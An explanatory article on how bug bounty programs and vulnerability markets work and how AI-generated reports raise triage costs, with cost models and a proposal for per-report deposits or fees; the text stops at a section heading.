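# Redesigning bug bounties and vulnerability markets when AI makes flaws cheap to find and reports costly to check

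## How software flaws are reported, sold and checked

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect in software that someone could use to break its security. Many companies and open-source projects run bug bounty programs, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for valid flaws they find in the software. Google's program paid out $17 million in 2025, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Other buyers want the same flaws to break into the computers that run the software. A finder, anyone who discovers a flaw with or without AI, therefore has to decide where to report or sell it.

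AI has made it easy to find a flaw and write a report about it, but checking whether the report is true still takes a skilled person's time. As a result, according to Computing, curl, a widely used tool for moving data over the internet, suspended its bounty in January 2026, and the software company Nextcloud paused its own in April. In October, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) described a freeze on Google's bounties for open-source code. Experienced finders also use AI to find real flaws faster, so software owners cannot simply discard every report written with its help.

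### A flaw, an exploit and a chain

An online shop might show each customer's invoice at a web address that ends in a number. A customer with invoice 5012 changes the number to 5011 and sees a stranger's invoice. The flaw is that the shop's server doesn't check who is asking. An exploit is working code, or a set of steps, that uses a flaw to do something the software should not allow. Here it could be a short script that requests every number in turn and saves thousands of customers' names and addresses.

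Now suppose the shop's password-reset page accepts a customer's e-mail address and the amount of their last purchase as proof of identity. An attacker could not easily guess the amount, but the invoice shows it. A script that reads the invoice and then resets the password can take over any account. An exploit that uses two or more flaws in sequence like this is called a chain.

*What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026) separates the defect, the exploit, the full chain and durable access to the target, which buyers treat as different goods, and puts the value of a flaw with no demonstrated impact near zero. Exploits also differ by timing. *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* (Zrahia, 2024) uses "zero-day" for an exploit that attackers have before the flaw is public and before a patch exists. An "n-day" is an exploit for a flaw that is already public.

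### The life of a report

Suppose the shop has a bounty program and a finder reports the invoice flaw. Most owners hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to run their programs. According to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), the owner decides which systems are in scope and how much to pay for a flaw, while the platform takes in and checks reports, handles disputes and payments, and sets the rules on who may submit. GitLab, whose software programmers use to store and review code, publishes its internal instructions for its side of the work as *HackerOne Process*, which can be used to follow the invoice report through each step.

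The finder submits a report through HackerOne describing the flaw, how to reproduce it and what an attacker could gain. The report starts in the state "New". The next step is triage, which means checking whether the flaw is real, previously unreported, in scope and serious. In what HackerOne calls managed programs, its own analysts do the first round. One of them explains in HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side* that they remove duplicates and reports that need no action, then pass the valid ones to the owner.

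Bugcrowd's engineers check reports in a fixed order, set out in the company's *Managed Triage Guide* (2023). They first confirm that the report is in scope and look for an earlier report of the same flaw, which requires only reading. They then repeat the finder's steps, choose a standard category and gather information on impact from similar past reports. To repeat the invoice finder's steps, an engineer might open two accounts at the shop, buy something with each and try to read one account's invoice while logged in to the other.

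If the attempt fails, the finder may have left out a detail, or there may be no flaw. HackerOne's analysts can move such a report to "Needs More Info" and ask the finder for more detail. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, a report that stays in that state for more than 30 days closes automatically, without penalty to the finder. A plausible false report can take several rounds of questions to rule out.

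A report that passes the platform's validation goes to the GitLab security engineer on duty. GitLab usually trusts that validation, but its engineers repeat it when the impact or severity is unclear. They build their own test instead of running the finder's, which could be malicious. They also search for duplicates in earlier HackerOne reports and GitLab's own list of known problems.

A duplicate is a valid report of a flaw that someone else has already reported. It normally earns nothing because only the first valid report gets the bounty, so finders race to report first. GitLab makes two exceptions. If the later report demonstrates a worse effect than the first, its author receives the difference between the two awards. If it reveals that GitLab wrongly dismissed the first report, GitLab reopens the first report and thanks the later finder with $100 for a low-severity flaw or the usual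 initial payment for a more severe one.

Next the engineer rates the severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula that turns the answers to a few standard questions into a score from 0 to 10. An attacker with an ordinary customer account can exploit the invoice flaw over the internet, without special conditions or help from the victim. The attacker can read a great deal of private data but cannot alter or disable anything, so the flaw scores 6.5, or medium. The chain that takes over accounts also lets the attacker alter data and lock customers out, which raises the score to 8.8, or high. GitLab scores each new flaw in a chain separately for the public record but bases payment on the score of the whole chain, so finders earn more for connecting two flaws than for stopping at the first.

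The engineer proposes an award to colleagues on a "bug bounty council". One of them must approve a low or medium award, and two must approve a high or critical one. GitLab pays part of a medium or larger award at triage and the rest when the fix ships or after 30 days, whichever comes first. The engineer also files the flaw in GitLab's tracker with a due date, and a product team writes the fix. HackerOne has a "Retesting" state, in which the finder confirms that the fix works. GitLab makes the issue public 90 days after the patch. For low and medium reports, software files the report and notifies the product managers, and an engineer verifies the score afterwards.

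Reports that fail along the way close in other states, and on HackerOne each closing state moves the finder's public reputation.

| Closing state | Meaning | Change in reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The owner has fixed the flaw | +7 |
| Duplicate | The owner already knew of the flaw | +2, 0 or −5, following the outcome of the original report |
| Informative | The information is valid but calls for no action | 0 |
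| Not applicable | The report contains no reproducible issue | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no legitimate flaw, or is abusive | −10 |

The validity rate of a program is the share of submitted reports that triage accepts as real vulnerabilities, but platforms' labels do not all match that definition. Bugcrowd's *Understanding substates* classes an informational report, such as one about a risk the owner has chosen to accept, as both rejected and valid. If 10 of 100 reports describe flaws the owner will fix, 15 are informational and 75 are wrong, the validity rate is 10 percent, but counting every report Bugcrowd labels valid gives 25 percent. Bugcrowd also describes "triaged" in two ways. It tells finders that a triaged report may be valid and needs another review, but in *Assigning Submission Statuses* it tells owners that an engineer has confirmed the report as valid and unique. Anyone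 comparing two programs, or one program before and after a rule change, first has to establish how these terms are defined in each case.

Some large software owners do all of this themselves. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) explain that Google's engineers triage every report and that most reports lead to no bug in any product. A single report can also lead to several bugs, and the engineers merge those that share an underlying cause. Google publishes maximum rewards, and its reviewers set the final sum, adjusting for how exploitable the flaw is and how good the report is. Wang and colleagues drew their main data from 2023 and 2024, partly to avoid the later rise of AI tools, so the low yield appears to predate the current surge in reports.

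### The buyers

A finder's outside option is the best they could get for a flaw other than the bounty. It depends on who else wants the flaw and what they want it for.

Software owners pay for information about flaws so they can fix them. A few third parties buy it for the same reason. The Zero Day Initiative, which the security company Trend Micro funds, buys flaws from finders, uses the information to improve its own products and always tells the software's maker. It pays less than other buyers, according to The Register's *So you’ve got a zero-day* (2018), but its sellers know that a repair will follow.

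The gray market is the legal or tolerated sale of exploits to brokers and governments that do not tell the software's owner. *What is the right price for a security vulnerability?* explains that these customers want a steady supply of exploits that work every time. Stephen Sims, who teaches exploit writing and sells exploits himself, told Infosecurity Magazine for *The Murky Market for Zero-Day Bugs* that sellers are barred from discussing the flaw with anyone and may wait up to six months for payment. The prices brokers advertise are maximums, and some exploits have sold for much less.

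A ransomware gang buying access does not care whether it comes through a stolen password, an n-day or a zero-day if the result is the same, according to *What Is a Bug Worth?*, whereas a government client pays for access that someone maintains over time. The invoice flaw would probably interest no broker, since it exists on one shop's server and the shop can fix it at any time, though a thief might want the customer data. For many flaws in ordinary websites, the realistic alternatives to a bounty are therefore crime, publication or doing nothing.

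### Why a flaw is hard to sell

The seller of a software flaw must convince the buyer that it exists, but the proof can reveal how it works. Miller (2007) described this problem in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* after trying to sell two exploits, one of them with some success. If the seller demonstrates the exploit on their own machine, the buyer may suspect that the machine is rigged, but if the seller uses the buyer's machine, the buyer can record the demonstration and keep the method.

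A seller can give away a flaw just by describing it. Miller's example is a file-transfer server with a memory error that an attacker can trigger without logging in. An expert who knows only this can study the small amount of code that runs before login and find the flaw without paying. If the seller says the flaw affects every version after 3.21a, the buyer knows to look at what changed after that version. Miller wrote long before AI tools could search code cheaply, and such tools presumably make a hint more useful to a buyer who does not intend to pay.

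Miller's best remedy was for the buyer and seller to meet in person. The buyer installs the software from their own discs on a machine the seller brings. The seller then breaks into the machine over a cable and takes it home. This is slow and expensive, and a seller could still cheat by modifying the hardware.

Delay is also a risk for the seller, because a flaw can lose nearly all its value in a day if the owner patches it, someone announces it, or an unrelated update happens to block the exploit. Rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same flaw, can cause this loss without warning. Yet Miller reported that high-end sales typically took one to two months and sometimes more than four. The loss is more gradual on the black market. Zrahia points out that criminals still pay for an exploit after the patch, and that the price falls as fewer unpatched systems remain.

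A buyer also cannot be sure of holding the only copy of an exploit, because the seller still knows what was sold. In December 2005, two or three competing Russian groups were selling an exploit for the same flaw in Windows image files for $4,000, according to a Kaspersky analyst quoted in Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006).

A bounty program avoids much of this by having the finder reveal everything first and trust the owner to pay. The finder can accept those terms because the owner has published its prices and wants more reports in future. But the owner must then use its own or the platform's skilled staff to check whether the flaw is real, whereas on Miller's market the seller goes to great lengths to prove it.

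### Early theories of vulnerability markets

Before most companies paid for flaws, several researchers worked out what such payments could achieve. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a product's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. The product's owner offers a reward for every distinct flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. The owner can then claim that breaking the product costs at least the reward. A criminal who offers less than the reward should find no sellers, because finders earn more from the owner.

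To avoid overpaying, Schechter suggested starting the reward low and raising it over time. Suppose three testers could find the same flaw at costs of $400, $900 and $2,000. The cheapest tester would prefer to wait for a higher reward, but at $900 the next tester has reason to start looking. The cheapest therefore reports the flaw just before then, and the owner pays about $900. *How to Buy Better Testing* (Schechter, 2002) developed this idea into a market for defect reports, and *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) treated the rising reward as an auction and used auction theory to adjust it.

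Schechter's argument about criminals depends on each finder selling a flaw only once, but a finder can take the reward and also sell a copy. Schechter considered a finder who sells cheaply to several buyers, and answered that one of them would report the flaw to collect the reward. That answer holds only if the owner accepts anonymous reports, which is hard for programs that judge finders by their records.

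Rainer Böhme's survey of market types, which Financial Cryptography summarized, compared bug challenges (rewards that the owner posts, as in a bounty program), bug auctions, brokers, exploit derivatives and cyber-insurance. Exploit derivatives are tradable contracts that pay a fixed sum if a given security event happens. Böhme judged both derivatives and insurance acceptable, but preferred derivatives as a timely indicator of security. Miller doubted that finders would make much money from derivatives. If a known specialist in Oracle's software began buying contracts on an Oracle flaw, other traders would copy the purchases and reduce the specialist's profit.

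The brokers in Böhme's survey bought flaws and shared them with a closed group of subscribers, who paid, per year, more than ten times the reward for one report. In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, Kannan and Telang (2005) asked whether the public gains from this kind of business. They compared it with the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which took voluntary reports without paying for them, gave the software's maker time to prepare a patch and then warned everyone. In their model, an honest finder and an attacker race to discover one flaw. A single broker sets the finder's reward and the subscription fee, and users decide whether to subscribe.

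The broker profits from leaking flaws. Suppose the finder and the attacker would each discover a flaw with probability 0.4 during the software's life. The finder discovers it first with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.4/2) = 0.32. If the broker protects its subscribers and then leaks the flaw, a subscription prevents an attack in all of those cases. If the broker keeps the flaw secret, a subscription helps only when the attacker would later have found it unaided, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4/2 = 0.08. Leaking makes a subscription worth four times as much, but exposes everyone without one to attack.

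Kannan and Telang concluded that an unregulated market of this kind almost always does worse than CERT. A ban on leaking helps, but even then the market beats CERT only under certain conditions. A publicly funded body that pays finders and warns everyone always beats the market. Its payments make the honest finder search harder, which discourages the attacker by lowering the attacker's chance of finding the flaw first. With the values Kannan and Telang used for one of their graphs, raising the reward from zero to 20 units cuts that chance from 7.3 to 4.6 percent.

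The result applies only partly to the gray market, where brokers sell secrecy and have no reason to leak. It also assumes that every report describes a real flaw, which AI has made harder to defend. Later theory mostly kept that assumption. Oyama and colleagues note that the 2024 model they build on, by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, counts only successful discoveries and leaves out the owner's cost of processing reports. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags modeled the checking of invalid reports, but not attackers racing for the same flaws. In 2026, Oyama and colleagues modeled both, with a single coefficient for the owner's triage burden, and found that the size of that burden determines whether anti-spam rules help or hurt the owner.

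## Estimating what checking costs and why weak reports get sent

Whether a new rule helps a bounty program depends on what it costs a finder to send a report, how many reports arrive, what share describe real flaws and what each one costs to check. Companies published figures for all four in 2026. Most of these companies sell security tools or run bounty platforms.

### What it costs to find a flaw

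In Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*, Steven Yu, a researcher at the security company TrendAI, puts the average cost of finding a flaw at about $20. Yu's team and researchers from CHT Security spent three days building a system that searches plugins, the add-ons for the website software WordPress. An AI model reads a plugin's source code and suggests likely flaws. The system then installs the plugin on a temporary machine and attacks it through a web browser to test each suggested flaw. In 72 hours it found more than 300 critical flaws, using about 222 million tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Yu calculated the $20 average from the token count, which implies a total bill of about $6,000.

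The $20 does not include the three days of building or the work of confirming each flaw by hand, which Yu said took the team 30 to 60 minutes. At $120 an hour, confirming a flaw costs $60 to $120, three to six times the cost of the search. The search cost also depends on the target. More than a million WordPress plugins exist, many of them written by a lone volunteer, and Yu warned that other software might not yield flaws at this price.

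Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports a similar price for finding a flaw in WordPress itself, even though it gets far more scrutiny than its plugins. In July 2026 the company's researchers used the model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a flaw that lets an attacker run code on a site without logging in, the first of its kind in almost a decade. The search took roughly ten hours and about $25 of computing. But one success doesn't show how often such searches succeed, and a finder who wants to repeat it also has to pay for the failed attempts.

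Failed runs can add a lot to the cost of finding a flaw, as Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model show. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) analyzed the company's published numbers in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* The run that found a showcased flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole campaign of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and produced "several dozen" findings. If that means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833, before anyone outside Anthropic had checked it.

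Pesoli and colleagues therefore divide the combined cost of searching and checking by the number of real findings. They apply this to another Anthropic project, in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 searched the Firefox browser for two weeks. Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, so someone had to read about five reports for each real flaw. Anthropic did not publish the cost of the search. If it was between $5,000 and $20,000, each accepted flaw cost $227 to $909 to find. If an expert needs half an hour to two hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking adds $255 to $2,545 per accepted flaw. With these trial values, checking costs about as much as searching, or more.

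Turning a flaw into an exploit costs even more. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox flaws and got two crude exploits, which worked only in a test version with some of the browser's defenses removed.

Wordfence (2026), which pays for flaws in WordPress software, awarded $37,054 in April 2026, an average of $205.86 per valid report. At Yu's costs, a finder who confirms a plugin flaw by hand spends $80 to $140 and keeps $66 to $126 of the average bounty, provided the plugin has enough users to qualify. Most of that spending goes on confirmation, which a finder can skip. In Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share of reports whose finders said they had used AI rose from 16 percent in late November 2025 to about 66 percent by the following April.

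### What it costs to check a report

Elastic, which makes search and monitoring software, runs its bounty program through HackerOne. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, a senior security engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, which often includes setting up a copy of the software to repeat the finder's steps. Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 600 to 850 a year previously. At 45 minutes each, that is about 40 hours a week, or one engineer's full-time work, and most of it goes on reports that Elastic closes without action. Elastic now has an AI system make a first assessment for about $2 a report, although a person still decides each case.

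Microsoft's experience suggests that a false report can take longer to check than a true one. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) relays figures from a conference talk. Microsoft receives around 10,000 reports a month, ten times as many as before, and an engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem does not exist. About 24 percent of reports now contain nothing to fix, so checking them takes at least 2,400 hours a month, enough to occupy 15 engineers full time. The share had been as high as 42 percent, but at the old volume that would have been only about 420 reports a month.

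It makes sense that a false report would take longer to check than a valid one. An engineer can stop after reproducing a flaw once, but a failed attempt does not show that the report is false. Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, writes that obvious junk is easy to close and that plausible reports that turn out to be invalid take more work.

Bugcrowd's founder also explains that triagers don't close doubtful reports faster because the company designed its queues to almost never reject a real flaw. Wrongly rejecting a report is worse for the owner than spending an hour on a false one, because the owner misses a real flaw and perhaps loses the finder's goodwill, and the next person to find the flaw may not report it at all. So a skilled person spends time on every plausible report, which was manageable while plausible false reports were rare.

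A few reports also cost far more to check than the rest, so an owner who times only typical reports will underestimate the average cost. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* describes a report so vivid that the security company's engineers spent part of a weekend on a call trying to reproduce it before finding that the sender had made it up. Suppose one report in 100 occupies four engineers for ten hours each. At $120 an hour, that report costs $4,800 to check, which adds $48 to the average cost per report.

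### How many reports arrive, and how many are right

In March 2026 Bugcrowd announced that its queues had grown by more than 334 percent in three weeks, which it later attributed almost entirely to low-quality reports. A queue counts only the reports still waiting, so it can grow much faster than the number arriving. If 1,000 reports are waiting, and 1,000 arrive and 1,000 leave each week, then doubling the arrivals for three weeks raises the queue to 4,000, an increase of 300 percent. Bugcrowd's figure shows that triage fell behind quickly, but not that finders sent four times as many reports.

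In a press release of April 21, HackerOne (2026) announced that submissions had risen 76 percent in a year to a record in March, and that about 25 percent were confirmed as exploitable, the same share as before. Rice's *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* gives the March total as 46,947 and treats the steady share as evidence that the increase is not just noise. There is still much more wasted work, because the other 75 percent grew from about 20,000 reports a month to about 35,000. If each of the extra 15,000 took 45 minutes to check, they would occupy about 70 more analysts full time.

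Lee (2026), who runs HackerOne's triage, reports in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the company's volume in the third quarter was 130 percent higher than a year earlier and 22 percent higher than in the second quarter. Lee adds that the proportion of good reports is improving. By then HackerOne had begun to require proof of identity from anyone submitting to a bounty program and had given program owners more control over who could submit, so the improvement may come from the new rules, from finders' better tools, or from both.

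Security reports to curl increased in both number and quality. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), by curl's maintainer Daniel Stenberg, describes reports arriving in spring 2026 at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them written with AI. The maintainers confirmed 15 to 16 percent as vulnerabilities, equal to or slightly above the 2024 rate. By then curl had stopped paying bounties, so this is the validity rate of an unpaid program.

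A few months earlier, according to Bugcrowd, curl had received 20 reports, none of which identified a real vulnerability. The share of valid reports in that period could still have been above zero. If it were 5 percent, 20 invalid reports in a row would happen about 36 percent of the time. But it was probably below curl's spring rate of 15.5 percent, because at that rate such a run would happen only about 3 percent of the time.

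| Whose reports | How many | Share that passed | What passing means |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, all programs | 46,947 in March 2026 | About 25% | Valid and exploitable |
| Anthropic's search of Firefox | 112 in two weeks | 20% | Mozilla accepted the report as a vulnerability |
| Sophos | 7,091 since December 2017 | 19% | Sophos paid for the report |
| curl | Twice the 2025 rate, spring 2026 | 15–16% | The maintainers confirmed a vulnerability |
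| Elastic | Reports that passed HackerOne's own AI filter | About 30% | Elastic's AI assessment did not reject the report |
| Microsoft | About 10,000 a month, autumn 2026 | Up to 76% | There was something to fix |

Most of these shares cannot be compared, because the last column differs in every row. Sophos paid for 1,343 of its 7,091 reports, but a payment count leaves out most duplicates. Elastic's 30 percent was measured after another company's filter had removed the worst reports. Microsoft's 76 percent would include a report of a minor defect that an attacker could never use. Even HackerOne has two figures. HackerOne's *Hai Triage*, a page advertising its automated triage, puts invalid submissions at 60 to 80 percent, which implies a validity rate of 20 to 40 percent.

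Programs also receive different mixtures of reports. Lee finds that the surge has affected public programs, which anyone can enter, more than private ones. Elastic accepts less than 10 percent of reports for some kinds of flaw and more than 50 percent for others, so programs that attract different kinds can have different validity rates even if the same people write the reports.

### False reports, trivial reports and duplicates

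Reports fail for different reasons, and an owner can prevent some failures more easily than others. A false report describes something that does not happen, like the made-up one that took up a weekend at Sophos. The sender could have found the error by trying the steps.

Many other rejected reports are accurate but do not describe a vulnerability. Several features of Elastic's software are designed to fetch data from an address the user supplies, and finders report this as a flaw that lets an attacker send requests from the server. Others report that they can read version numbers or source code, although Elastic publishes the code. About 40 percent of reports about crashing or overloading a service rely on sending it thousands of requests at once, which Elastic's rules exclude. Asking for a demonstration does not remove these reports, because the steps work when a finder tries them, but clearer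 rules about what counts as a valid report might.

A batch of reports that curl received in November 2026 shows how large this group can be. The maintainers had asked Anthropic to scan their code, and its scanner reported 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five. Of the rest, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described. The validity rate was 11 percent, yet 41 of the 45 reports pointed to a real defect. Most of the work for curl was deciding which defects mattered to security and then fixing them.

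Duplicates have become more common because, according to Lee, many finders run AI code-scanning tools over the same public repositories and report the same flaws. Even careful finders cannot avoid this, since they normally cannot see what others have already sent. A duplicate usually takes the owner less work than a false report that needs testing, but a finder who expects to be second has less reason to spend an hour confirming the flaw before reporting it.

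### Fixing as the next limit

A valid report protects nobody until the owner repairs the flaw. Pesoli and colleagues therefore add the costs of preparing, reviewing and releasing a fix to their cost per finding, which already covers searching and checking. AI has sharply reduced the cost of searching, but the other costs are mostly skilled labor, and Pesoli and colleagues expect them to set the limit on how many flaws software owners can repair.

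HackerOne's data fit this. In the year when submissions rose by 76 percent and the share that were valid stayed level, Rice reports, customers fixed only about 19 percent more flaws. At those rates, a company that used to receive 100 valid reports a month and fix them all would now receive 176, fix 119 and add 57 to its backlog every month. Customers seem to choose sensibly what to fix first, since the median time to repair a critical flaw has fallen below 15 days. HackerOne sells a service that speeds up this work, so it has an interest in describing a crisis, but it had no obvious reason to understate its customers' repairs.

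AI can also write the fixes, but somebody still has to approve them. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a single fix may change how a program reads its input or which older versions it works with. One person can review one such fix carefully, but a hundred take longer to understand than to produce. The researchers suggest that each fix come with a test, an explanation of what was unsafe and a note of what else the change might break.

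Mozilla's experience shows that a well-equipped owner can handle a large number of flaws. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 and credited Mythos with finding 271 of those fixed in Firefox 150. It already had systems for running tests in parallel, removing duplicates, checking patches and preparing releases. A volunteer project has none of these, and its maintainers work unpaid in their evenings. Pesoli and colleagues conclude that companies that depend on open-source code should check a flaw and write the patch before reporting it, and that projects should measure accepted fixes per hour of maintainer time. Their evidence comes mainly from campaigns that large organizations chose to publish, which probably makes AI-assisted searching look better than it is on average.

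### When a report is worth sending and when it is worth checking

Suppose a report has a probability *p* of being valid. The bounty is *B*, and sending the report costs the finder *c*. A finder who cares only about money sends it when the expected payment exceeds the cost:

*p* × *B* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / *B*

The owner pays *k* to check the report and gains *G* if it is valid, where *G* is what the owner saves by learning of the flaw, minus the bounty and the cost of the fix. Checking is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds its cost:

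*p* × *G* > *k*, or *p* > *k* / *G*

Nothing makes these two thresholds equal. An imaginary program, called the example program from here on, shows how far apart they can be.

| Quantity | Value in the example program |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,000 a month |
| Validity rate | 5% |
| Time to check one report | 45 minutes |
| Cost of an engineer's time | $120 an hour |
| Cost of checking one report (*k*) | $90 |
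| Bounty (*B*) | $2,000 |
| Cost of sending one report (*c*) | $2 |
| Owner's net gain from a valid report (*G*) | $4,500 |

The 45 minutes is the middle of Elastic's range, and the hourly cost is near the bottom of the range Pesoli and colleagues assumed. The validity rate is set below most that companies have published, to represent a program under strain. The bounty, the cost of sending and the owner's gain are round numbers chosen for illustration. The example ignores duplicates, but a program that receives many can treat *p* as the chance that a report is both valid and first.

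Finders send reports to the example program whenever the chance of being right exceeds $2 / $2,000, or 0.1 percent. The owner should check a report only when that chance exceeds $90 / $4,500, or 2 percent. A report with a 1 percent chance is therefore worth sending but not worth checking, because the finder spends $2 for an expected $20, while the owner spends $90 for an expected $45.

Checking all 1,000 reports takes 750 hours and costs $90,000 a month. Only 50 reports are valid, so the owner spends $1,800 on checking for each valid report, nearly as much as the bounty. The program is still worth running, because the valid reports bring a net gain of $225,000 before checking costs and $135,000 after. If finders sent another 1,500 worthless reports a month, checking them would use up the remaining gain.

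One sender can do a lot of this damage. Suppose someone sets up an automated pipeline that sends 1,000 reports, each with a 0.2 percent chance of being right. The pipeline costs $2,000 to run and earns two bounties on average, worth $4,000 in total. The bounty program's owner would spend $90,000 checking the reports to gain $9,000.

A program can come out ahead overall even when many of its reports cost more to check than they are worth. Suppose 200 of the example program's reports come from careful finders who are right 20 percent of the time, and the other 800 come from finders who are right 1.25 percent of the time. The careful group supplies 40 valid reports, worth $180,000, and costs $18,000 to check, so the owner is $162,000 better off. The other group supplies ten valid reports, worth $45,000, and costs $72,000 to check. The owner would do better to ignore the 800 if it could tell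 them apart from the 200. Telling them apart has become harder because an AI model can give a baseless report the same structure and confident tone as a good one.

Before AI, the work of writing a report discouraged people from sending most weak ones. According to Bugcrowd, a convincing report used to require understanding the code, reproducing the issue, building a demonstration and explaining the impact. If that took four hours and the finder valued an hour at $40, sending a report cost $160 and was worthwhile only if the report had more than an 8 percent chance of being right. Every report above that threshold was also worth checking. But the same work discouraged finders from sending reports with a 2 to 8 percent chance of being right, which the owner would have wanted to see. In the example program, the finder's and owner's thresholds are equal when sending a report costs $40.

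Raising the bounty from $2,000 to $4,000, with everything else unchanged, widens the gap between the two thresholds. The finder's threshold falls to 0.05 percent. The owner's net gain drops by $2,000, leaving $2,500, so the owner's threshold rises to 3.6 percent. A larger bounty may also attract better finders, which this calculation leaves out.

The model also explains why finders often don't check their own reports, even when they could. Suppose an AI-generated candidate has a 5 percent chance of being real, and the finder could check it in half an hour, at a cost of $60. Sending it unchecked yields an expected $100 minus the $2 cost of sending it, or $98. Checking first and sending it only if it is real yields about $40. Checking saves the finder only the $2 sending cost in the 95 percent of cases where the candidate is false. It would save the owner $90 in each of those cases, or an average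 of $85.50 per candidate. The finder could check for less than it costs the owner, but has no financial reason to.

The model fits some senders less well. Bugcrowd identified novices who send whatever an AI agent produces as one source of weak reports. These novices act on what they believe their chance of being right is. A novice who thinks a report is 30 percent likely to be right, when the real figure is 1 percent, expects $600 from a $2,000 bounty and would still send the report if sending it cost $40.

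Bugcrowd also traced some accounts to security companies that appeared to be using its triage service to train their own AI systems. The companies sent thin reports from several accounts and used the verdicts to teach a model which findings were valid. Rejections are useful to such a company too. If a verdict is worth $5 to it and a report costs $2 to send, it will send even a report that has no chance of earning a bounty, so lowering the bounty will not deter it.

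The owner's threshold for checking a report depends on how much work its staff can take on. If the example program has only three engineers for triage, they can check 640 of the 1,000 reports in a month. If they choose at random, they find 32 of the 50 valid ones. Spending 45 minutes on a hopeless report then costs the owner more than $90, because the engineer could have checked a typical report with an expected gain of $225. A shortage of people to write fixes also raises the threshold. Once the owner has more confirmed flaws than it can repair, another is useful mainly if it is serious enough to be fixed ahead of one of them. If that reduces the net gain from another valid report to $900, a report is worth checking only if it has at least a 10 percent chance of being right.

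## Charging a deposit or a fee for each report

In the example program, a finder profits from sending any report with more than a 0.1 percent chance of being right, but the owner loses money by checking reports with less than a 2 percent chance. The owner can close that gap by charging a deposit or a submission fee for each report. The program returns a deposit unless it judges the report worthless, and it never returns a fee.

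### How large the charge has to be

Let *p*\* be the owner's threshold for checking a report. Suppose the finder puts down a deposit *D*, recovers it if the report is valid and loses it otherwise. The finder's expected profit is then:

*p* × *B* − *c* − (1 − *p*) × *D*

The owner wants a finder whose chance is exactly *p*\* to break even. Setting the profit to zero at that point gives the deposit:

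*D* = (*p*\* × *B* − *c*) / (1 − *p*\*)

In the example program, this deposit is (0.02 × $2,000 − $2) / 0.98, or about $39. With the deposit, a finder whose report has a 1 percent chance of being valid expects to lose about $21 by sending it. A careful finder who is right 20 percent of the time still expects to make about $367 per report.

A fee of *p*\* × *B* − *c*, or $38, sets the same threshold as the deposit. Finders above the threshold pay more under the fee. A careful finder sends five reports for each valid one, so each valid report costs that finder four lost deposits ($156) or five fees ($190). A finder who is always right pays nothing under a deposit and $38 a report under a fee. But with a fee, the owner doesn't have to decide who deserves a refund.

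Either charge would stop the senders who cost the example program the most. The 800 weak reports a month, each with a 1.25 percent chance of success, would no longer be worth sending, and the owner's monthly gain would rise from $135,000 to $162,000. The automated pipeline would lose nearly $39,000 in deposits to earn $4,000 in bounties. Security companies that send hopeless reports to collect verdicts for training AI would also stop, because they would lose $39 to get a verdict worth $5.

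Overconfident novices are harder to deter. A novice who wrongly believes a report has a 30 percent chance of being right still expects to make about $571, so they send it. Losing the money may teach them something, as a reader argued in a comment on *Death by a thousand slops*, a blog post by curl's maintainer.

The $39 figure holds only if senders lose the deposit on every invalid report, but an owner may want to refund honest mistakes, such as accurate reports of behavior it doesn't count as a vulnerability. If senders lose the deposit on only half of invalid reports, their average loss halves, and the deposit has to double to about $78 to make up for it.

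The right deposit also depends on the bounty and the owner's workload. With a $4,000 bounty, the checking threshold in the example program is 3.6 percent and the deposit rises to $147. If a backlog of fixes raises the threshold to 10 percent, the deposit for a $2,000 bounty is $220. A single deposit for a whole platform would therefore be too low for some programs and too high for others.

A $39 deposit stops hopeless reports, but it doesn't persuade finders to check promising ones. Consider the AI-generated candidate that has a 5 percent chance of being real and would cost the finder $60 to check. With the deposit, the finder can expect to make $61 by sending it unchecked, down from $98, but only $40 by checking it first. Checking first is the better choice only if the deposit exceeds $61. But a $62 deposit would make reports worth sending only if they had at least a 3.1 percent chance of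 being real, so the owner would lose some reports with a 2 to 3 percent chance that it would have wanted to see.

### When careful finders lose the money

Suppose the example program charges a $78 deposit and intends to keep it only when a report is careless. A careful finder who is right 20 percent of the time sends four invalid reports for each valid one. If triage wrongly judges one in four of those invalid reports careless, the finder loses $78 per valid report, or about 4 percent of the $2,000 bounty. With a $200 bounty, the loss would be 39 percent.

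Wrongly rejecting a valid report costs the finder much more, but mainly because of the lost bounty. If triage wrongly rejects one valid report in 20 and keeps the deposit, the finder loses an average of $104 per valid report, only $4 of it from the deposit. Oyama and colleagues count the risk of wrongful rejection as part of the participation cost, which is everything a program's rules make a finder spend or risk to report. Finders who expect unfair verdicts will stay away even without a deposit, but a deposit gives them one more reason.

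### From unwanted e-mail to bug reports

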